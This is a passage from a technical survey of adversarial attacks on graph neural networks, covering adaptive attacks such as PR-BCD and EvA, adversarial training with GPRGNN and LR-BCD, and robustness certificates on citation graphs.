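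Geisler and colleagues introduced the soft median, the defence in the last row, alongside their attacks on large graphs. It measures the distance $c_u$ between each neighbour's vector and the median of the neighbourhood, and multiplies that neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to $e^{-c_u/T}$. The result is close to a median when $T$ is small and close to an ordinary average when $T$ is large. In the earlier example, a new neighbour with a score of −2.0 lowered the average from 0.4 to −0.2 and flipped the label. With $T=0.2$, that neighbour gets almost no weight, and the soft median is 0.38.

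### Testing with and without knowledge of the defence

The original papers mostly computed attacks on an undefended GCN, then gave the altered graph to the defence. The attack was typically Nettack or Metattack, the 2019 poisoning attack that had defeated the GCN in the comparison with Markov networks. This tests whether the defence can remove changes chosen to hurt a different model. Two of the seven defences had faced harder attacks. The paper on SVD-GCN tried an adapted attack, though one that spread fractional links across the whole graph, and Geisler and colleagues ran gradient attacks directly on their soft median.

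Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the trained model and every defensive step. They first worked out how each defence operates. If a defence had a step that blocks or distorts gradients, they replaced that step with a smoother one while searching for an attack, then measured the damage on the unmodified defence. They also chose an attack loss that does not waste budget on nodes already misclassified. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and the first on SVD-GCN took three days. ProGNN needed a collection of adjustments.

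The experiments used Cora-ML and CiteSeer with five random splits, and covered evasion and poisoning, against the whole test set and against single nodes. Budgets went up to 15% of the edges for attacks on the whole test set, and up to twice the target's degree for attacks on single nodes, which may well be enough to change the target's correct label. The result at each budget used only the strongest of several attacks. Many of the defences did poorly with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned both the defences and the GCN to be more robust at the same clean accuracy.

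To summarise a whole range of budgets, they compared each defence with an ordinary neural network that ignores the links and so cannot be affected by changes to them. Let $c(b)$ be the accuracy that remains after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and let $a$ be the accuracy of the network without links. The score for attacks on the whole test set is the area

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

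where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Beyond that point, one would do better to throw the links away. For attacks on single nodes, the score is simply the area under the curve.

### How much robustness was left

The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora-ML, attacks on the whole test set cut its accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another while changing at most 5% of the edges. Almost half the defences were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and the soft median kept some advantage in some settings, but less than originally reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

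Tuning the undefended GCN accounts for part of this result. With standard settings it would have been easier to beat, so some of the defences' earlier gains may have come from a weak baseline. This still counts against the defences, because anyone considering one could tune a GCN instead.

More accurate models also tended to be more robust on Cora-ML, which Mujkanovic and colleagues contrast with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues described for images. Some of this relationship is built into the score, because the area starts at a budget of zero and higher clean accuracy therefore increases it. Results from a handful of models on one graph also can't show whether the best possible defence would have to give up accuracy.

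The most effective attacks differed between defences. Adding links to well-connected nodes helped against SVD-GCN, because such links fit the broad pattern that the low-rank approximation preserves. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. Adding misleading neighbours usually does more harm than deleting links, but it is much less effective against a defence that discounts those neighbours. A single set of altered graphs is therefore unlikely to expose every weakness.

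Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is much weaker evidence of robustness. In their comparison of attacks across models, the attack designed for a model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, and SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test made up of the graphs designed for the other models.

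### Attacks that keep neighbours similar

Several of these defences are based on an observed difference between an attacker's links and the original ones, often observed in Nettack's attacks alone. On homophilous graphs, the usual difference is that harmful links join unlike nodes. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard delete or discount such links, and ProGNN discourages them. An attacker who knows this can choose only links that pass the filter. The Cora-ML graph in these experiments has 2,485 nodes, so even a filter that rejected 95% of all possible new neighbours would leave about 120 for each target. *GPromptShield* (2026) still gives this dependence on hand-chosen properties as the main reason graph defences fail against adaptive attacks.

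Even against the soft median, a moderate score can do more damage than an extreme one. In the example above, a new neighbour with a score of −0.1 lowers the result to 0.36, slightly further than the neighbour with −2.0 does, because −0.1 is close enough to the median to keep some weight.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea with the similarity reward they had introduced for attackers who add new nodes. Suppose an attacker could link $u$ to $v$. In a linear GNN, adding a node $w$ linked to both, with suitably chosen features, has the same effect on the prediction for $u$. The attacker can then go on adjusting the features of $w$, so without a defence, adding nodes can do at least as much damage as changing links. The reward is meant to stop these adjustments from making $w$ so unlike $u$ that a filter removes it. If $h_w$ is the cosine similarity between an added node's features and the combined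 features of its neighbours, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{w}h_w$$

over the $m$ added nodes, where a lower $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ means more damage and $\lambda$ sets the importance of similarity.

The table shows how this affected defences that filter by similarity. Each figure is the highest accuracy, in percent, that any such defence reached under the strongest of the attacks on Cora. Computers is a graph of products that people buy together, and arXiv is a citation graph with about 169,000 papers.

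| | Cora | CiteSeer | Computers | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| Added nodes, no reward for similarity | 83.1 | 74.7 | 86.0 | 67.0 |
| Added nodes, with the reward | 42.2 | 61.1 | 80.9 | 45.6 |
| Network that ignores links, for comparison | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

On all four graphs, the best filter was less accurate after the attack than a network that ignores the links. Chen and colleagues computed the attack on an ordinary GCN without access to the defended models, so the attacker only needed to know the general kind of defence.

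The reward helped the attack much less against other kinds of defence. On Cora, the best of a wider group of robust networks kept 70.3% accuracy under the same attack, and the best network that also used normalisation and adversarial training kept 76.9%. Averaged over all the models in the study, the reward lowered accuracy on Cora only from 61.1% to 58.1%. A larger $\lambda$ made the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN, so an attacker who doesn't know whether a filter is present has to choose which case to prepare for.

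### How far to trust gradients on a graph

PGD is the standard test for image classifiers, and most of the strongest attacks on graphs also follow gradients. To do so, they relax the yes-or-no choice of links. PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), the method Geisler and colleagues proposed for large graphs, works like this:

1. It gives each candidate pair of nodes a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair, which means adding a missing link or removing an existing one. During the search, a missing link counts as a link of weight $p$, and an existing one has weight $1-p$.
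2. It computes gradients for a random block of pairs and raises $p$ where that increases the loss.
3. It adjusts the numbers so that their sum is at most the budget $\Delta$. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on the method, describes this as enforcing the budget in expectation. Ten pairs with $p=0.3$ use up a budget of three, for example.
4. It keeps the promising pairs, replaces the rest of the block with new random ones, and repeats. At the end it draws whole graphs according to the probabilities, and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget.

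The blocks solve the memory problem. PubMed has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and a typical block contains 500,000 pairs, or about one in 390.

They do not change what a gradient measures. Consider again the node with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in its neighbourhood. If it has a link of weight $p$ to a node with a score of −2.0, the average becomes

$$\frac{1.2-2p}{3+p}.$$

At $p=0$ the slope is −0.8, so by the gradient, flipping one whole link should lower the average by 0.8. The actual drop is 0.6. Flipping two such links lowers the average by 0.96, compared with 1.6 by the gradient and 1.2 by doubling the drop from one flip.

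With a median, an attacker who judges each link separately makes the opposite error and underestimates the links' combined effect. One new neighbour with a score of −2.0 lowers the median from 0.4 to 0.35. Three such neighbours lower it to −0.85, a fall of 1.25, whereas three times the single effect is only 0.15. The attacker would therefore conclude that no link is worth adding. An attack on images can avoid the first kind of error by taking small steps, since pixels can take intermediate values.

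*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. For every node it examined, it found links whose gradient had the wrong sign, and pairs of links that changed the loss in one direction when flipped separately but in the other when flipped together.

### Searching without gradients

EvA is an evolutionary attack that doesn't use gradients. In most experiments it starts with 1,024 random sets of flips, each within the budget, applies each set to the graph, and counts how many predictions the model still gets right. It then combines parts of the most damaging sets, makes some random changes, and repeats this 500 times. New flips have to touch a node under attack, and the search stops targeting nodes the model already misclassifies.

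The next table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, in percent, when test nodes arrive after training. Without an attack, the accuracy was 81.1%.

| Edges changed | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, across their experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best previous attack. EvA still lowered accuracy more when no node's degree could grow by more than half, a limit that makes the attack less likely to change a node's correct label. With this limit and 5% of edges changed, accuracy was 60.2% under EvA and 71.1% under the corresponding version of PR-BCD.

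Results for single targets support the explanation about combined flips. PR-BCD did better when the attacker could make only one change, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes of Cora-ML and EvA on two.

The choice of objective also mattered. A reimplementation of the genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues tried in 2018 left the GCN at 78.9% accuracy with 5% of edges changed. Replacing its smooth loss with a count of correct predictions lowered accuracy to 54.0%, close to the result of the full EvA. Gradient methods cannot optimize accuracy directly because it changes in jumps. But PR-BCD uses a loss that tracks accuracy fairly well, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that it also gets stuck in poor solutions. More memory or more steps hardly improved PR-BCD, while EvA kept improving.

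EvA's lead depends on the setting. In the transductive setting that most early experiments used, a GCN's accuracy under the three attacks differed by no more than about two points at budgets of 15% and 20%. On the arXiv graph, plain EvA was no better than PR-BCD at a budget of 1%, lowering accuracy to 66.9% compared with PR-BCD's 66.3%. EvA lowered it to 61.1% only after Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the target nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time, which also made PR-BCD considerably stronger.

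The search can take about half a million evaluations of the model, and few real attackers could run that many unnoticed. This is not a problem for someone testing their own defence. EvA needs only the model's outputs, so a defence cannot defeat it by making the gradients uninformative. The soft median was again the most robust defence. By changing about 5% of the edges, EvA reduced the accuracy of several ordinary and robust models below that of a neural network that ignores the links, but it needed to change at least 20% to do the same to the soft median. EvA still did more damage to the soft median than PR-BCD had, so part of the soft median's advantage in 2022 came from weaker attacks.

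### Defences published since

Newer defences are not always tested this way. In *KCES*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for relying on simple rules and fitting particular attacks. Their method groups the nodes into provisional classes, measures how hard these are to learn from the graph, and removes the edges whose deletion would change this measure the most. On Cora, after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, a GCN was 83.0% accurate with this defence and 53.1% accurate without it.

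Jia and colleagues used five standard attacks, all of which altered the graph before the defence was applied. None of them took the new score into account, and the paper's list of limitations does not mention adaptive attacks. An attacker could in principle look for harmful links with low scores, much as attackers found similar neighbours. The theoretical bound on the error after removing a link gets larger as that link's score rises, so it does not show that removing high-scoring links helps. Only the experiments support removing them.

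The same experiments show that standard attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is. SVD-GCN, one of the methods compared, was still 61.9% accurate on Cora after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The adaptive attacks of 2022 had cut its accuracy to 24% or less on a graph with the same number of nodes and edges, by changing at most 5% of the edges.

Ngo and colleagues repeat the warning about adaptive attacks in their 2026 benchmark, but exclude attacks designed around a defence's mechanism because they want to measure a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method. This is reasonable, since few real attackers know everything about a model. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about the worst case, and the similarity-preserving attack needed no access to the defended model.

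In this benchmark, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs. With one change per target, attacks succeeded against it on average about 5% of the time in evasion and 6% in poisoning, compared with roughly 30% for most attacks on a plain GCN. But a simple, partly random attack was the most effective of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models, which suggests that the more elaborate attacks lost much of their advantage because they were designed for another network. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on the defended models and found only marginal differences. Running a gradient attack directly on a defended model may help little unless someone also adapts the attack to the defence, because it can get no signal about links that a filter removes.

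A low error rate under attack can also mean that the defence has stopped using the graph. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, GNNGuard deleted every link, and none of the attacks changed any predictions.

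## Adversarial training on graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their 2022 tests. It is one of the few defences that have remained effective for images, but the first attempts to train GNNs against changes to edges gained little. In 2023, Gosch and colleagues found that most of this small gain came from a flaw in the experimental setup. They corrected the flaw, switched to a more flexible network, and obtained a much larger improvement.

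### One altered graph per training step

For images, the training objective of Mądry and colleagues gives every training image its own worst alteration. When the training data are one graph $G$ with $m$ labelled nodes, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\big).$$

The maximum is now outside the sum, so each training step uses a single altered graph, and the attacker has to divide one budget among all the labelled nodes.

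Nobody can solve this exactly, so training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting its weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph. The attack has to start again after every adjustment, because changes to the graph that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. Gosch and colleagues first trained for ten rounds on the clean graph, then ran 20 steps of a gradient attack before each weight update.

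### Predictions that leaked from the clean graph

The usual citation benchmarks have few labels, often 20 per class. To make use of the other nodes, some earlier methods combined adversarial training with self-training. A first network $f_{\theta'}$ learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a label for every unlabelled one. A second network then trains on all $n$ nodes, with these predictions (pseudo-labels) standing in for the missing labels. This adds a second sum to the loss:

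$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big).$$

In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. Their true labels stay hidden, but their pseudo-labels are predictions made on the clean graph. The second network is therefore trained to reproduce these predictions for the test nodes while an attacker changes the edges around them.

Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. During adversarial training, a PGD attack could change 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training without self-training could make the network less robust. The results were similar with other networks, on CiteSeer, and when the attack could change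 fewer edges during training. Gosch and colleagues also list eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting.

### A stored graph as a perfect defence

A short proof shows why that setting is unsuitable for testing a defence against evasion. Let $L(f)$ be the number of test nodes that a model $f$ misclassifies in the clean graph, and $L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the largest number that an attacker can make it misclassify. Take any GNN $f$ and build a new model $\tilde f$ that stores the clean training graph and uses it in place of whatever graph it receives:

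$$\tilde f(G')=f(G)\quad\text{for every } G'\in\mathcal B(G).$$

The attacker's changes have no effect on $\tilde f$, and its predictions on the clean graph are those of $f$. Hence

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)=L(\tilde f)=L(f),$$

which is perfect robustness at no cost in accuracy.

The stored graph also solves the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. An attacker is free to change nothing, so every model makes at least as many errors under attack as on the clean graph. If $f^*$ makes the fewest errors on the clean graph of all the networks available, then for any other network $h$,

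$$L_{\text{adv}}(h)\ \ge\ L(h)\ \ge\ L(f^*)\ =\ L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*).$$

High accuracy under attack in the transductive setting does not rule out that a network is ignoring changes to the graph. Such a network would be useless as a real defence, because it would also ignore honest changes. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a flexible network, with self-training and an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. On Cora it was 82.0% accurate before an attack and still 81.4% accurate after PR-BCD, the gradient attack for large graphs, had changed that many edges. Their explanation is that the network had stopped using the edges and had memorised which pseudo-label goes with which features.

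In the inductive setting, the quantity to minimise is an expectation over the graphs $G_+$ that may arrive,

$$\mathbb E_{G_+}\Big[\max_{G'_+\in\mathcal B(G_+)}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\mathbf 1\big[f(G'_+)_i\ne y_i\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathcal I$ contains the new nodes and the bracket counts the errors on them. The proof now fails at its first step, because the stored graph has no entry for a new node. To use that node's edges, the model has to read them from the graph it receives, and it has no record of which ones the attacker added. Memory still helps in one respect. As Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out, a model could easily undo changes between two nodes that were both present in training, so an attack tests the model properly only if it changes edges at the new nodes.

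Self-training is legitimate in the inductive setting, because the nodes that receive pseudo-labels are not the ones in the test.

### Learning how much each neighbourhood counts

Correcting the setting did not make adversarial training work for a GCN. Gosch and colleagues suspected that the GCN is not flexible enough. Training can change how it processes features, but not how much each neighbour contributes, which depends only on the nodes' degrees.

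Networks with learnable diffusion can adjust this. GPRGNN first applies an ordinary neural network to each node's own features, which gives a matrix $H$ of class scores that does not depend on the links. It then mixes these scores over neighbourhoods of increasing size:

$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH.$$

The matrix $\hat A$ contains the GCN's neighbour weights, so $\hat A^kH$ combines the scores of nodes up to $k$ steps away. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ are learned with the other parameters and can be negative. Gosch and colleagues used $K=10$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the network ignores the links, and if only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, it behaves like a single GCN layer. APPNP, an older network, has the same form with fixed coefficients.

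The node with a score of 0.4 and neighbours with 0.5 and 0.3 shows the difference. After the attacker links it to a node with a score of −2.0, the average over the neighbourhood is −0.2, and a classifier that uses only this average gives the wrong label. A network that has learned $\gamma_0=0.7$ and $\gamma_1=0.3$, with a plain average in place of $\hat A$, computes

$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times(-0.2)=0.22,$$

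and the label stays. But the same coefficients make it harder for neighbours to correct a misleading node. If the node's own score were −0.2 and the attacker did nothing, the average would be 0.2, which is right, while the mixture would be $-0.14+0.06=-0.08$, which is wrong. Adversarial training can look for the coefficients that give the best compromise for the attacks it meets.

Another kind of flexibility also seems to help. The graph attention network (GAT) computes each neighbour's weight from the features. On inductive CiteSeer with 25% of the edges changed by PR-BCD, a GAT reached 48.0% accuracy with self-training alone, and adversarial training raised this to 59.8%. For a GCN, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 43.8%.

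### A limit at every node

What a network learns from adversarial training depends on which changes it has to withstand. Earlier methods limited only the total number of changes. Gosch and colleagues give 798 changes as a 5% budget for Cora-ML, but this appears to count each edge twice. Akhondzadeh and colleagues list 7,981 edges for this graph, so 5% is about 399, which is still a lot when most papers in the graph have fewer than three links. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, many of the nodes it misclassified had received more changes than they originally had links.

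Adversarial training penalises the network for predicting anything other than a node's original label, even when the attacker's changes are large enough to have altered the correct label. If the attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, only the node's own features still reliably indicate the original label, so the network learns to rely on them.

The learned coefficients fit this account. After training with only a global budget, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ stood out, $\gamma_4$ less so, and the coefficients for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Some of a node's information returns to it through its neighbours after two steps, so even powers of $\hat A$ partly repeat what the node already has. On a small social network of karate club members, GPRGNN trained this way made almost no use of the friendships.

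Gosch and colleagues therefore wanted to train against an attacker with a limit at each node as well. Such limits were common in attacks on a single target, but no attack on many nodes at once could handle them. Their solution, LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), keeps most of PR-BCD and replaces the step that enforces the budget:

1. As before, the attack takes a random block of node pairs and uses gradients to score how much flipping each pair would help.
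2. It sorts the pairs by score and goes through them from the top.
3. It accepts a pair if there is room left in the global budget and in the local budgets of both nodes. If there is room for only part of a flip, it accepts that part.
4. It repeats this with new blocks, then makes a last pass that accepts only whole flips.

Suppose the attacker can change two edges in total, and the best candidates are a–b, a–c and c–d, in that order. With only a global budget, the attacker takes the first two. If only one edge at node a may change, LR-BCD takes a–b, skips a–c and takes c–d. This greedy pass may not find the best combination, but when Gosch and colleagues removed the local limits, LR-BCD did about as much damage as PR-BCD.

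The local budget was half the node's degree, rounded down. A paper with two or three links can have one link changed. A paper with a single link can have none changed, so an attacker can affect it only by changing links between other nodes. The attacker also cannot link a target to a single-link paper, which a GCN would weight heavily as a neighbour. LR-BCD is therefore a much weaker attacker than PR-BCD with the same total budget, and results under the two are not interchangeable.

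It is less clear that training without local limits discards the graph on larger data. On four citation graphs, GPRGNN was 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate on clean data after training with PR-BCD than after training with LR-BCD. After PR-BCD training, it reached 79.9% on Cora, whereas a network without links reached 61.8% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two experiments used different splits, and pseudo-labels from a GNN can carry some of the information in the links. Even so, the gap suggests that GPRGNN still used the links to some extent.

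### Results for nodes that arrive after training

For the main experiments, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back for evaluation. During training, the attacker could change 20% of the edges. At test time, the budget was up to 25% of half the test nodes' total degree. On CiteSeer, where papers have fewer than four links on average, even the maximum budget is less than one change for every two test papers.

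The table shows accuracy on CiteSeer, in percent. The rows with adversarial training used LR-BCD and also included self-training.

| Network and training | No attack | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, self-training | 73.1 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
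| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Soft median, ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost 3.6 points of accuracy under the LR-BCD attack, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary GCN. It also did better than the soft median, the most robust of the earlier defences, and was about as accurate on clean data as the other networks.

Adversarial training accounts for only 6.4 of the 24.8 points that separate the two networks under attack. Switching to GPRGNN contributed the first 5.5 and self-training the next 12.9. Self-training no longer leaks information here, so its contribution is real, but it comes from having many more training examples rather than from training against an attacker. The averages cover three random splits, with standard errors of around four points, so the 6.4 is uncertain. By the same calculation, adversarial training contributed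 2.4 points on Cora, 8.9 on Cora-ML and 12.9 on PubMed.

Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which, unlike attack results, cannot overstate robustness because an attack searched poorly. The certificates apply to a smoothed version of each network, which takes a majority vote over many randomly altered graphs. For the adversarially trained GPRGNN on CiteSeer, 69.1% of test nodes had a correct prediction that no three added edges could change. The share was 44.1% for the ordinary GPRGNN and 1.7% for the GCN, although smoothing had already reduced the GCN's accuracy to 38.3%.

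Adversarial training seems to improve robustness even without homophily. In Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, linked pages often belong to different classes. With a 25% budget, the LR-BCD attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Squirrel from 42.0% to 15.8%, an ordinary GPRGNN's from 40.0% to 28.4%, and an adversarially trained GPRGNN's from 37.8% to 33.8%. All three were poor classifiers even before the attack, and adversarial training lowered the GPRGNN's clean accuracy by about two points.

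Results on the much larger arXiv graph were less encouraging. All its training nodes have labels, so self-training could not help. Adversarial training with a 5% budget raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% when LR-BCD changed 5% of the edges, but lowered it from 50.3% to 48.4% when PR-BCD changed 10%. APPNP, whose coefficients are fixed, gained more in the same two tests, rising from 52.4% to 56.5% and from 46.9% to 50.4%. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure explains these results. The method does make training feasible at this size, since it needed less than 20 gigabytes of memory, whereas an attack that tracks every possible edge would need several terabytes.

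### Newer attacks

EvA, an evolutionary attack published by Akhondzadeh and colleagues in 2025, is a harder test of adversarial training than the gradient attack PR-BCD. On Cora-ML, with 20% of the edges changed and no local limits, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 48.7% for an ordinary GPRGNN and 57.5% for one trained against LR-BCD. EvA reduced it to 34.5% and 50.0%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy by more under EvA, but the trained network was considerably less robust than it had appeared under gradient attacks. The gain was smaller for a GCN trained against PR-BCD, from 35.4% to 41.9%.

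Nobody has tested the 70.1% on CiteSeer in the same way. Akhondzadeh and colleagues have a version of EvA that respects local limits, but they report its results only for networks with ordinary training. With a 20% budget, this version lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by about three points more than LR-BCD did on CiteSeer and about six points more on Cora-ML. The 70.1% for the robust network is therefore probably a little too high.

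Training against EvA, the stronger attack, was not clearly better than training against LR-BCD. When EvA changed 5% of the edges, a GPRGNN trained against EvA was 60.9% accurate, compared with 63.4% for one trained against LR-BCD. The difference is within the variation between splits.

### Other ways to train

Results on graph transformers also support the idea that flexible networks benefit most from adversarial training. Foth and colleagues report that it substantially improves the robustness of graph transformers, which can learn to be robust much better than ordinary GNNs. They first needed a suitable attack to train against. Some graph transformers use the shortest path between two nodes, which is undefined for half an edge, so gradients are unavailable. Foth and colleagues replaced such parts with versions that give the same answer on real graphs and change smoothly in between. For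 shortest paths, an edge of weight 0.5 counts as a distance of two, and the network interpolates between the values it has learned for whole distances.

In other recent work, Mafi and colleagues train against changes to features instead of edges. A gradient attack with several steps multiplies the computation in each training step, so they use their formula for the best attack on a linearised GCN, which requires no gradient search. They report that this training recovers a substantial part of the accuracy lost to their own attack on Cora and CiteSeer. PGD had done more damage than the formula on Cora, so testing the trained model against PGD would be more informative.

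*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes perturbing the vectors inside the network after each layer, since both feature changes and edge changes affect these vectors. As with Torkamani's theorem for Markov networks, such a perturbation need not correspond to any graph an attacker could produce. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach to attackers who falsify training labels, and tests it against published attacks of this kind.

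Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, question whether one network should learn accuracy and robustness together. An attacker with a shared budget leaves the receptive fields of some nodes unchanged. If $\lambda$ is the share of such nodes, the training loss is $\lambda$ times the clean loss on them plus $1-\lambda$ times the attacked loss on the rest. They argue that these two terms conflict. A larger training budget puts more weight on the second term, but the network then also trains on neighbourhoods so distorted that the original label no longer fits.

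This is less persuasive for GPRGNN than for a two-layer GCN. With ten steps of diffusion and a fifth of the edges changed, almost every node in a small citation graph must be within reach of a change, so $\lambda$ is close to zero. Yet in their experiment on Cora, adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy only from 81.1% to 79.5%.

Their alternative is a separate network that repairs the graph before an ordinary classifier uses it. To train it, they add 1.5 times as many random edges as the graph already has, delete a fifth of all the edges, and vary the weights of the rest. The network learns to tell which edges are original. At test time, it re-estimates the weight of every edge up to five times, then passes the weighted graph to the classifier.

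Lee and Park tested this on Cora in the inductive setting, using attacks that could follow gradients through both the repair step and the classifier. When PR-BCD changed 25% of the edges, GPRGNN was 51.8% accurate with self-training alone, 61.1% with adversarial training, and 70.6% with ordinary training and the repair network. The last combination had a clean accuracy of 81.6%. Adversarial training lowered a GCN's accuracy from 52.7% to 51.7%, consistent with the earlier finding about fixed message passing.

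On this evidence, adversarial training is no longer the strongest defence against gradient attacks on edges. But all the attacks in the comparison used gradients, which may become less reliable when computed through five rounds of repair. Testing with a search such as EvA, which needs only the final predictions, would show how much of the repair method's advantage remains.

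## Guarantees for many predictions made from one graph

A defence that withstands EvA could still fail against a better search. A certificate rules this out because it also covers changes that nobody has tried. Researchers originally developed the two main kinds of certificate for independent inputs such as images. Margin bounds track how far an attacker's changes can shift the network's outputs, and randomised smoothing uses a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Both can be adapted to a single node of a graph, but adding up the results for many nodes causes problems.

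### Bounds on the worst-case margin

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, adapted margin bounds to a GCN whose attacker changes binary features, such as the words in a paper. Let $f_t(X')_c$ be the network's score for class $c$ at the target node $t$ when the features are $X'$, and let $y^*$ be the predicted class. The worst-case margin over another class $y$ is

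$$m(y)=\min_{X'\in\mathcal X_{q,Q}}\big[f_t(X')_{y^*}-f_t(X')_y\big],$$

where $\mathcal X_{q,Q}$ allows at most $Q$ changed features in total and at most $q$ at any one node. If $m(y)$ is positive for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The calculation can leave out everything outside the target's receptive field.

The minimum is still hard to compute because the network sets negative hidden values to zero, which makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann use a relaxation that Wong and Kolter introduced for ordinary neural networks. It first computes the lowest and highest input, $R$ and $S$, that each hidden unit can receive under attack. If $R$ is negative and $S$ positive, the relaxed unit may output anything that is at least zero, at least its input, and no higher than the straight line from $(R,0)$ to $(S,S)$. For example, if a unit's input can range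 from −1 to 3, its real output for an input of 1 is 1, but the relaxed attacker may choose any output from 1 to 1.5. This attacker is stronger than the real one, so a positive margin against it guarantees a positive margin against the real one.

Letting features take fractional values does not strengthen the attacker further, as it normally would, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution with whole-number features. This problem is a linear program, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin. A standard choice of dual variables therefore produces a certificate with about as much computation as running the network once per class. The dual solution can also be used to choose which features an attacker should change. If those changes fool the real network, they prove that the node is not robust. On three citation graphs, at most 30% of the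 nodes were left without a proof either way.

The table shows the percentage of nodes with a certificate against any 12 changes, when the attacker could alter at most 1% of the features at each node.

| Training | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 17 | 15 |
| With a penalty for small worst-case margins at labelled nodes | 74 | 54 | 62 |
| With the penalty at all nodes | 91 | 76 | 63 |

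The penalty hardly changed accuracy on unlabelled nodes. But the last row includes nodes whose margins training directly enlarged, so nodes that arrive later might do worse. On Cora-ML, nodes of medium degree withstood the most changes. Extra neighbours dilute the effect of each change, but they also give an attacker more nodes whose features can be changed.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gave the first certificate of a GNN's robustness to changes in links. More recent methods compute bounds in other ways, including those in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) and *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), which covers separate graphs, such as models of power grids.

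### Smoothing with separate rates for adding and deleting

Randomised smoothing does not require any analysis of the network's weights. It turns a base network $f$ into a new classifier that takes a majority vote over random alterations $\phi(G)$ of the input:

$$g_v(G)=\arg\max_y\ \Pr\big[f_v(\phi(G))=y\big].$$

For images, $\phi$ usually adds normally distributed noise to every pixel. For yes-or-no data, the obvious counterpart is to flip each entry with the same small probability. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) use this noise in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* and prove that their guarantee is the best possible for it if nothing else is known about the network.

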